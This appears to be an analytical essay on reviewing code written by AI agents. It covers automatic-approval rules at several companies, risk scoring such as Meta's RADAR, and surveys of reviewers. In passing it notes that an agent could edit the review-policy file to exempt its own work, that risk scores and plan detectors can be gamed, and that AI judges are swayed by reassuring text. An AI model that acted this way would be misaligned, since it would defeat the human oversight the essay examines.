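*The End of Code Review* argues that people were never good at finding deep faults by reading code and are even less suited to checking hundreds of plausible lines from an agent. An AI reviewer, it argues, can consider the whole file, its tests and its history at once. According to the paper, review also takes 10% to 15% of developers' time at large organisations, and reviewers end up approving agents' code without properly checking it.

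Its only citation for rubber-stamping is a 2015 Microsoft article by Czerwonka and colleagues, which predates coding agents. Many teams may rubber-stamp, but that would only show that reviewers add little when they don't read the code. When METR's maintainers read code that had passed automated tests, they rejected about half of it, a figure adjusted for how strictly they judged human work.

The paper also overstates the benefits of AI review by calling it "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes per pull request and missed some bugs that people had caught, so a human reader could still help.

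Scion is better evidence for the second premise, because much of Anthropic's work depends on it. Seven people built it, along with a code review tool and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the company over in five months. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* notes that a similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, although Google's was harder in some ways.

According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, every engineer on the project considered Claude better than themselves at writing code. But they kept control of the design and often had to stop Claude when it broke a central constraint or made something too elaborate. Mynavi News adds that Claude sometimes used slow brute-force methods when a suitable tool already existed.

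The Scion team's experience shows that experts can supervise a large system without reading every line, at least for a few months. It doesn't show that human judgement adds little, because these engineers had designed the system and knew what each change ought to do. Someone who approves a change to an unfamiliar program from its stated purpose has much less knowledge to judge it by.

### Undoing mistakes

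Lopopolo defends merging with few checks when agents produce far more than people can attend to, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says this would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

Whether it is worth reading every change depends on how often review prevents a fault and how serious that fault would be. Suppose a review takes 39 minutes and prevents a fault in 2% of changes. The team then spends 32.5 hours on review for each fault it prevents (39 minutes ÷ 0.02). That is a waste if the fault is a wrong page count that an agent can fix in minutes, but worthwhile if the fault would leak customers' addresses. The calculation leaves out the delay while changes wait for review, which favours merging sooner, and the other benefits of review, such as shared knowledge of the code.

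Teams can make faults easier to undo. Anthropic's Claude Code team usually puts new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Employees use the new behaviour first, and the public version then goes out in stages. In the company's main repository, thousands of changes merge in parallel, so Anthropic concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, the step that puts code into use. Approving a merge there no longer means approving a release, so an unread merge is less worrying than at a company that releases every merge immediately.

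A team can only undo a faulty change once somebody notices the fault. At 30,000 merges a day, a fault that takes two days to appear has 60,000 later changes on top of it. Most will be unrelated, but some may depend on the faulty code. Turning off a feature flag also doesn't recover leaked data or a payment sent to the wrong account.

The slow decline of a codebase is harder to fix than a single bug. OpenAI's agents copied poor patterns that were already in the code, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. It now has agents look for these patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of a program built this way will stay coherent over years. The team's product was also an internal test version with hundreds of users, who could presumably tolerate more failures than paying customers.

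### The case for requiring a person

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines at OWASP (a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for developers) and Debian (a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system) require human review of every pull request, because of security concerns and the need for human responsibility.

A person has to examine each change before it is merged, for reasons of security and responsibility. She may notice something that tests and AI reviewers have missed, including an attempt to deceive them. However many bugs people find, if a change does harm, somebody should be able to say why it was merged and should have had a real chance to stop it. That must be a person who examined the change, because an AI reviewer can't answer for the harm and nobody can honestly answer for a change they never examined.

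Peer review also makes people answerable to one another. Newman and colleagues cite work by Alami, Jensen and Ernst, who found that AI review tools weaken this collective accountability, partly because the tools don't reciprocate and people have less contact with each other. A developer who carelessly approves a colleague's change may have to face that colleague the next day, and will soon need her own code reviewed. She has no such relationship with an AI reviewer. This is a reason to expect less care, but it doesn't show that more faults get through.

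Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. StrongDM's customers can still hold the company to its contracts whether or not an employee read the code. But the company may have no employee who can explain a fault in it and who could have prevented it.

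Requiring a person to approve each merge doesn't guarantee that anyone is able to review it properly. A developer who has to approve 40 changes a day would need 26 hours to give each one 39 minutes. If she approves them all anyway, she can be blamed for faults she had no real chance of finding. Requiring approval also doesn't by itself make reviewers engage critically. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, cited by Newman and colleagues, warn that "oversight degrades the overseer" and recommend ways to encourage that engagement.

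*The End of Code Review* concedes that automated approval leaves an accountability gap. It argues that teams should address ethical questions when they decide what to build and when they monitor the released product, and that they can govern AI review like any other automated check. This is partly convincing. Nobody expects a person to approve each automated test result, because somebody is already responsible for the tests.

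Whoever sets the rule for which changes AI may approve could answer for its consequences. That is probably enough when the change corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, but customers of an online shop could reasonably expect someone to have considered each change to how it handles payments. The arrangement only works if the rule has a named owner with the time and authority to tighten it when it fails.

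Some heavy users of agents also want people to keep a role. *Harness Engineering*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website that responds to OpenAI's account, argues that the checks around an agent should direct human input to where it matters most and needn't aim to eliminate it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says the company still wants experts to review legal risks, security-sensitive code and trust boundaries (where a system handles input it shouldn't automatically trust). It also says the company's product managers now write a lot of code. This is a good reason to involve an expert, since the person directing the agent may not be one.

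### What actual rules require

According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, Claude writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and every pull request must pass tests, an AI review for bugs and a separate automated security review. An AI classifier then rates each pull request's risk.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None |
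| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, the instructions given to the model | 1 |
| High | The most dangerous code and a few special cases | 2 |

A second classifier can send a change to another person for review even when the first would allow the merge without that review, and changes to some parts of the code always need human review. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems after release. When something goes wrong, the team asks which layer of checks should have caught it.

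The team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, and that person may be the author. It has deliberately given up separation of duties between people for those changes. A high-risk change needs two people, so at least one must be someone other than the author.

Any finding from the AI reviewers blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason. If authors can close discussions about their own changes, a low-risk change could be merged with a known fault without a second person agreeing to it.

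Between June and September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. An exact doubling and an exact 40% fall would mean 20% more reverts. That is still a good result for twice the output, but Anthropic sells the tools involved, and without a comparison group, the improvement may not be due to the review rules.

Other organisations draw the line elsewhere, including the firm in Chen and Stratton's interviews that had suffered outages.

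| Where the rule applies | What a merge needs | What can merge without a person's approval | What the rule doesn't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's AI team | Agents' checks against scenarios | Everything | Whether the scenarios cover what matters |
| OpenAI's product team | Satisfied AI reviewers | Everything | Whether anyone understands the code |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | Automated checks, plus people for riskier changes | Low-risk changes | Whether the risk rating is right |
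| The firm that had outages | A senior engineer's approval of AI-generated code | Not reported for other code | Whether authors admit to using AI |
| OWASP's and Debian's guidelines | Human review | Nothing | How closely the reviewer looked |

Most popular open-source projects have no explicit rule about AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required authors to disclose them, and 74% required human involvement. So fewer than 9% of the 1,000 projects had a written requirement for human involvement in AI contributions, and this requirement may mean only that the author must understand the code, not that a second person must check it.

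A written policy may still change what people do. Rahman and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found more disclosure of AI use and richer review discussion in repositories that had adopted one. But projects that take review seriously may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy may not be the cause.

Teams can now buy automatic approval as a product. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a test version of a service in which one agent reviews a pull request, another repairs problems, and a third can approve the result. The team writes the policy that determines which routine changes the third agent can approve and which need a person. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and advises most customers to start in a mode where the service only observes.

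An observation period lets a team compare the AI's decisions with its own before giving it any authority. But if people approve most changes without reading them, close agreement with their decisions is weak evidence that the AI's are sound. The team also has to protect the policy, which is a file in the same repository as the code. If an agent or developer can change that file without another person's approval, they can exempt their own work from review.

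## Allocating reviewers' attention: risk ranking and work moved to authors

A team that can't read every change closely can read some closely and give the rest a light check or none. Rules for automatic approval determine which changes may skip human review. The team still has to decide how to divide its reviewing time among the others and how much checking to hand back to authors.

Risk ranking means putting changes in order of the harm they are likely to do, so that reviewers can start at the top.

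### Reading 30 changes out of 100

Suppose a team receives 100 changes, 10 of them harmful. Reviewers have time to read 30 carefully, and they catch 60% of the harmful changes they read.

| How the team picks the 30 | Harmful changes among the 30 | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 on average | 1.8 |
| By a good ranking | 8 | 4.8 |
| By a perfect ranking | 10 | 6 |
| By a misleading ranking | 1 | 0.6 |

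With the good ranking, the team catches nearly three times as many harmful changes as with random choice, for the same amount of reading. Reading all 100 changes to the same standard would catch 6, so the team gets 80% of the benefit for 30% of the work. Even so, 5.2 harmful changes get through. Reviewers read most of these without noticing the fault, and no ranking can prevent those misses.

A misleading risk ranking is worse than no ranking. Suppose the score treats small changes as safe, but the web shop's worst faults come from one-line edits to its payment settings. Reviewers then spend their time on large, harmless changes. They may not notice the ranking is wrong, because they find few faults in what they read and conclude that the code is good.

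Authors can also manipulate a risk ranking. If everyone knows that changes over 200 lines get a close reading, a developer in a hurry will tell her agent to stay under 200. Even if she means no harm, the score becomes a worse measure of risk. A dishonest author has even more reason to learn what lowers the risk score.

Reading some changes at random limits the damage from a gamed ranking. Suppose reviewers read the top 20 changes and another 10 picked at random from the remaining 80. If the top 20 include 7 harmful changes, reviewers catch 4.4 on average, compared with 4.8 when following the ranking alone. If authors have gamed the ranking so that the top 20 include only one, reviewers catch 1.3 instead of 0.6. The team also learns from the random picks what kinds of harmful change the ranking misses, which it would otherwise learn only when something broke.

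### Risk scores at large companies

Large companies were already scoring changes by risk for another purpose. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day, a small fraction of which cause severe outages. The company used to block all changes during important sales periods, but now lets some through depending on their risk.

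Amazon's Prime Video has the same problem during live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) presents a model that identified 83% of risky changes on average across two datasets. The structural complexity of the code predicted risk much better than the number of lines added or deleted, which was a noisy predictor. Ranking changes by length alone is therefore probably a poor way to measure risk.

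Smaller teams can try *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool that scores changes for risk and can run on a single graphics card. It reads the commit message as well as the code, so authors may be able to influence the score through what they write there. Shahriar and colleagues found that AI models judging code are easily swayed by reassuring text around it.

Meta has published the most detail. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The paper gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents, but it doesn't present this as a measured result.

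Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, and the 1,000 ranked riskiest include 12 of those 20. A random 1,000 would include about 2. Even with a ranking this good, 988 of the flagged changes are harmless, so a reviewer would see only one bad change in about every 83 and might well start to skim.

Meta also uses the score to pick changes that nobody needs to read. Its RADAR system combines the score with fixed rules and an AI reviewer. For changes written by people, only the 5% with the lowest risk qualify by default. Changes from automated sources can qualify if they are in the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if the source has a good record. Meta's own AI coding tool has a separate record for each type of task, and it must have had no incidents and few reverts on that type in the last 60 days. An author would find a record like this harder to game than a score based on one change.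 Meta also sets daily limits on each type of task and gives people some time to object before an automated change is merged.

RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. Adams and colleagues report that reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that teams reverted them a third as often. RADAR deals with changes that Meta already expected to be safe, so these figures don't show that it reviews well. In the example above, the 9,000 unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the flagged changes' rate even if nobody reviewed them.

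The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may have been abandoned, in which case they couldn't have caused incidents. Even if every incident came from the changes RADAR merged, their incident rate would be only about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the lowest 25% of changes to the lowest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't suffer. They give no incident rate from before the threshold was relaxed, so readers can't check this. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

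An earlier Meta system scored changes in a way that could easily invite gaming. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that when a change exceeded the threshold during a code freeze, its author saw the score, the reasons for it and actions that might lower it. This helps if the author removes a real danger, but she may also find an edit that lowers the score and leaves the danger in place.

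### Predicting how much work a review will take

Some researchers try to predict how much effort a review will take instead of how much harm a change might do. Effort is easier to study because GitHub records comments and merges but not most harm.

Pansuriya and colleagues' best model for predicting merges had an F1 score of 0.958, which makes it look better than it is. Predicting a merge every time scored 0.957, because projects merged about 92% of the pull requests in the data. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the model would rank the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

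Effort was harder to predict. The information available when a pull request opened explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in the time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours. Much of the delay depends on factors that a pull request doesn't show, such as who is available that day. Predictions were about as accurate for agents' pull requests as for people's. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models only as advice. Some pull requests that looked clear and small turned out to have serious faults, and some that looked risky were routine for the project.

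Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, had more success with an easier task. They tried to predict which fifth of 33,707 agent pull requests would attract the most reviews and comments. Reading only the 20% with the highest predicted effort would cover 69% of these high-effort pull requests. Given one high-effort pull request and one from the rest, their model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, but this fell to 83% in repositories it had not seen before. Ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time, but only 65% in unseen repositories.

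A model like this can't replace a risk ranking. The size of a change was closely related to review effort in Dao and colleagues' data, but Prime Video found that it predicted risk unreliably. The one-line edit to the web shop's payment settings might get no comments. Past comments also reflect where reviewers chose to look, so a model trained on them can miss the same things reviewers missed.

It isn't obvious what a team should do with pull requests that are predicted to take a lot of effort. Reviewers could start with them, or send them back unread to save time. Dao and colleagues suggest quickly rejecting complex agent pull requests that come without a plan, but their software detects a plan by looking for words like "plan:" or "steps:", which an agent can add to any description. They also acknowledge that a size limit could be unfair to necessary large changes, and suggest exempting pull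 requests linked to a known issue.

### How reviewers say their work has changed

*Level Up!*, by Newman and colleagues, is the broadest study of how reviewers are coping. It combined the 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses at a company that was evidently Microsoft, where all four researchers worked at the time. They emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 9% responded. People who are unhappy about review may have been more likely to answer.

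Keeping up with the volume of review had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The most frequent complaint was large changes, which 47% encountered at least half the time. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often.

In the same survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said they are free to think about design because AI now fixes small faults before they see the code. But one said he reviews more pull requests "on the top level" because he has to pick what to focus on. The 71% may therefore include reviewers who have stopped reading line by line because they lack time.

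People seem to learn less from review than they used to. Exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring to 62% of respondents, and 50% found review less valuable for learning new ways to code. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

Most respondents had used AI to review code; 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed. Yet none of the researchers' four measures of AI use in review was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because having too much to review leads people to turn to AI, as it had for one interviewee. AI review may still help, but evidently not enough to make keeping up easier for its users than for everyone else.

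After relying on AI, 46% of respondents also worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves. The interviews and survey produced helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for this one.

### What reviewers find helpful

Newman and colleagues asked which practices people had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first, so it is approximate.

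| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Chosen by those who had used or seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Writing down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Encouragement or incentives from management | 27% | 16% | 59% |
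| Requiring a pull request to be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Blocking very large or complex pull requests | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assigning more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training and sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

The paper's summary lists organisational support for review first, then moving work to authors and tools, then prioritising reviewers' attention. However, the most popular single practice was a check by the author. Having authors run an AI review before asking a person for one also ranked first in a separate list of AI practices.

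Popularity partly reflects how common a practice is, since people could choose only from practices they had used or seen. The order in the last column isn't reliable either. Training does much better there, with 83% of the few people who knew it putting it in their top two, but those people may have had few other practices to choose from.

A separate question covered ways to allocate attention, so they can't be ranked against the practices in the table. The leading answers were being selective within a pull request, setting aside more time, reviewing a smaller part of the codebase and adjusting attention to risk. Their scores were too close to separate, so they don't show that reviewers find adjusting attention to risk more effective than setting aside more time.

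Newman and colleagues rightly caution that these answers show what people found helpful, not what works. Nobody in the study counted faults or timed reviews.

### Moving checks to the author

One interviewee thought there should be a rule that "you must carefully review your own code before you're asking my time". The author can rerun the tests, try the feature, read the diff and respond to an AI reviewer's comments before anybody else sees the change.

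Moving checks to authors may not reduce the total work. If the author spends fifteen minutes on checks that save the reviewer ten, the team loses five minutes. The team can still benefit if only two of its ten developers know the code well enough to review it, because their time limits the team's output.

The benefit could be large for a team close to its reviewing limit. The team that could do ten reviews a day fell behind when it received eight new pull requests a day and a third of them needed a second full review. If authors' checks reduced that share to one in eight, the team would need to do nine reviews a day and could keep up.

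Checking the agent's code also makes an author more likely to be able to explain it. But she brings any misunderstanding behind her request to the check as well, and nobody can easily tell whether she did the check, because a required box saying "I have reviewed this code" takes a second to tick. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to work through an AI review first, though they accept that this may not be enough by itself to free reviewers for larger questions, because authors and reviewers see a change differently.

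### Whose pull request gets read

Open-source reviewers also have to decide which strangers' pull requests to spend time on. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 respondents how they make this choice when a pull request seems to be mainly AI-written.

Only 19% of respondents used the same criteria for starting a review no matter who wrote the code. Two-thirds wanted tests or other automatic checks to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description (65%), followed by a very large change with no clear breakdown (51%) and missing tests for changed behaviour (51%).

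Respondents also said whether they would accept a change that had passed its automatic checks without asking for more explanation.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

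The gap is biggest for restructuring, where the reviewer has to trust someone's claim that nothing else has changed. The real gaps may be smaller, because the question about people always came first, which invited a contrast, and the question about AI put more emphasis on human explanation.

Respondents mostly thought stricter handling was fair when an author had left the explaining and testing to the reviewer, but unfair as a response to AI use alone. Faced with a newcomer who seemed to have submitted AI output and moved on, 56% would ask for a demonstration of understanding before reviewing, and only 13% would close a pull request that looked like unmodified AI output. A professional response to feedback (82%) and proper evidence of testing (81%) impressed them most. Only 23% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile, which helps contributors who don't have one yet.

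This is a reasonable standard, but reviewers don't apply it evenly. A third would expect higher quality from a newcomer they suspect of using AI than from established contributors, who may use agents just as much. Reviewers also have to guess who used AI and how. A newcomer who fixes a bug without AI and uses it only to improve his English could still end up with the kind of generic description that makes most reviewers postpone a pull request. Asking every author the same questions about a change would avoid this.

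Projects may also act more harshly than individuals say they would. Rahman and colleagues note that closing pull requests is the most common countermeasure in projects' written AI policies. They also cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell about 18% below its expected level as AI contributions grew. Some of those rejections were surely deserved, but the drop suggests that the growth in AI contributions is also hurting newcomers.

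### Smaller changes, evidence of testing and limits on open pull requests

Many reviewers want smaller changes, and developers at Google got first feedback on them much faster. But in an experiment by di Biase and colleagues, splitting changes didn't help reviewers find more defects. If an agent splits a 900-line feature into nine pull requests to get under a size limit, the reviewer still has to understand the same amount of code, now spread across nine pull requests.

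Reviewers strongly support requiring evidence of testing, but the requirement has no measured effect on the number of faults that get through. A third of the 171 people who proposed a team rule to Rahman and colleagues wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a screenshot for a change to how a page looks or a plan for undoing a database change. For a bug fix, some asked for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. This requirement suits the web shop's page-count bug, because a test with forty results would fail before the fix and prove that the bug was real, though not that it was the bug customers were complaining about. An agent can also produce a lot of weak evidence, which somebody then has to read.

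Limits on open pull requests have the least evidence of the three. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents suggested limiting how many AI-written ones each contributor can have open, but nobody in these studies measured the effect. By Little's law, if ten developers may each have two pull requests open and reviewers decide on ten a day, the average wait can't exceed two days (20 ÷ 10). The team doesn't finish any more work, since the remaining changes wait with their authors instead. But authors then have a reason to submit their most important changes first and to help clear the queue by reviewing other people's.

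Limiting only the number of pull requests encourages authors to put more into each one, and limiting only their size encourages authors to open more. A team that wants to control how much its reviewers have to read would need both limits.
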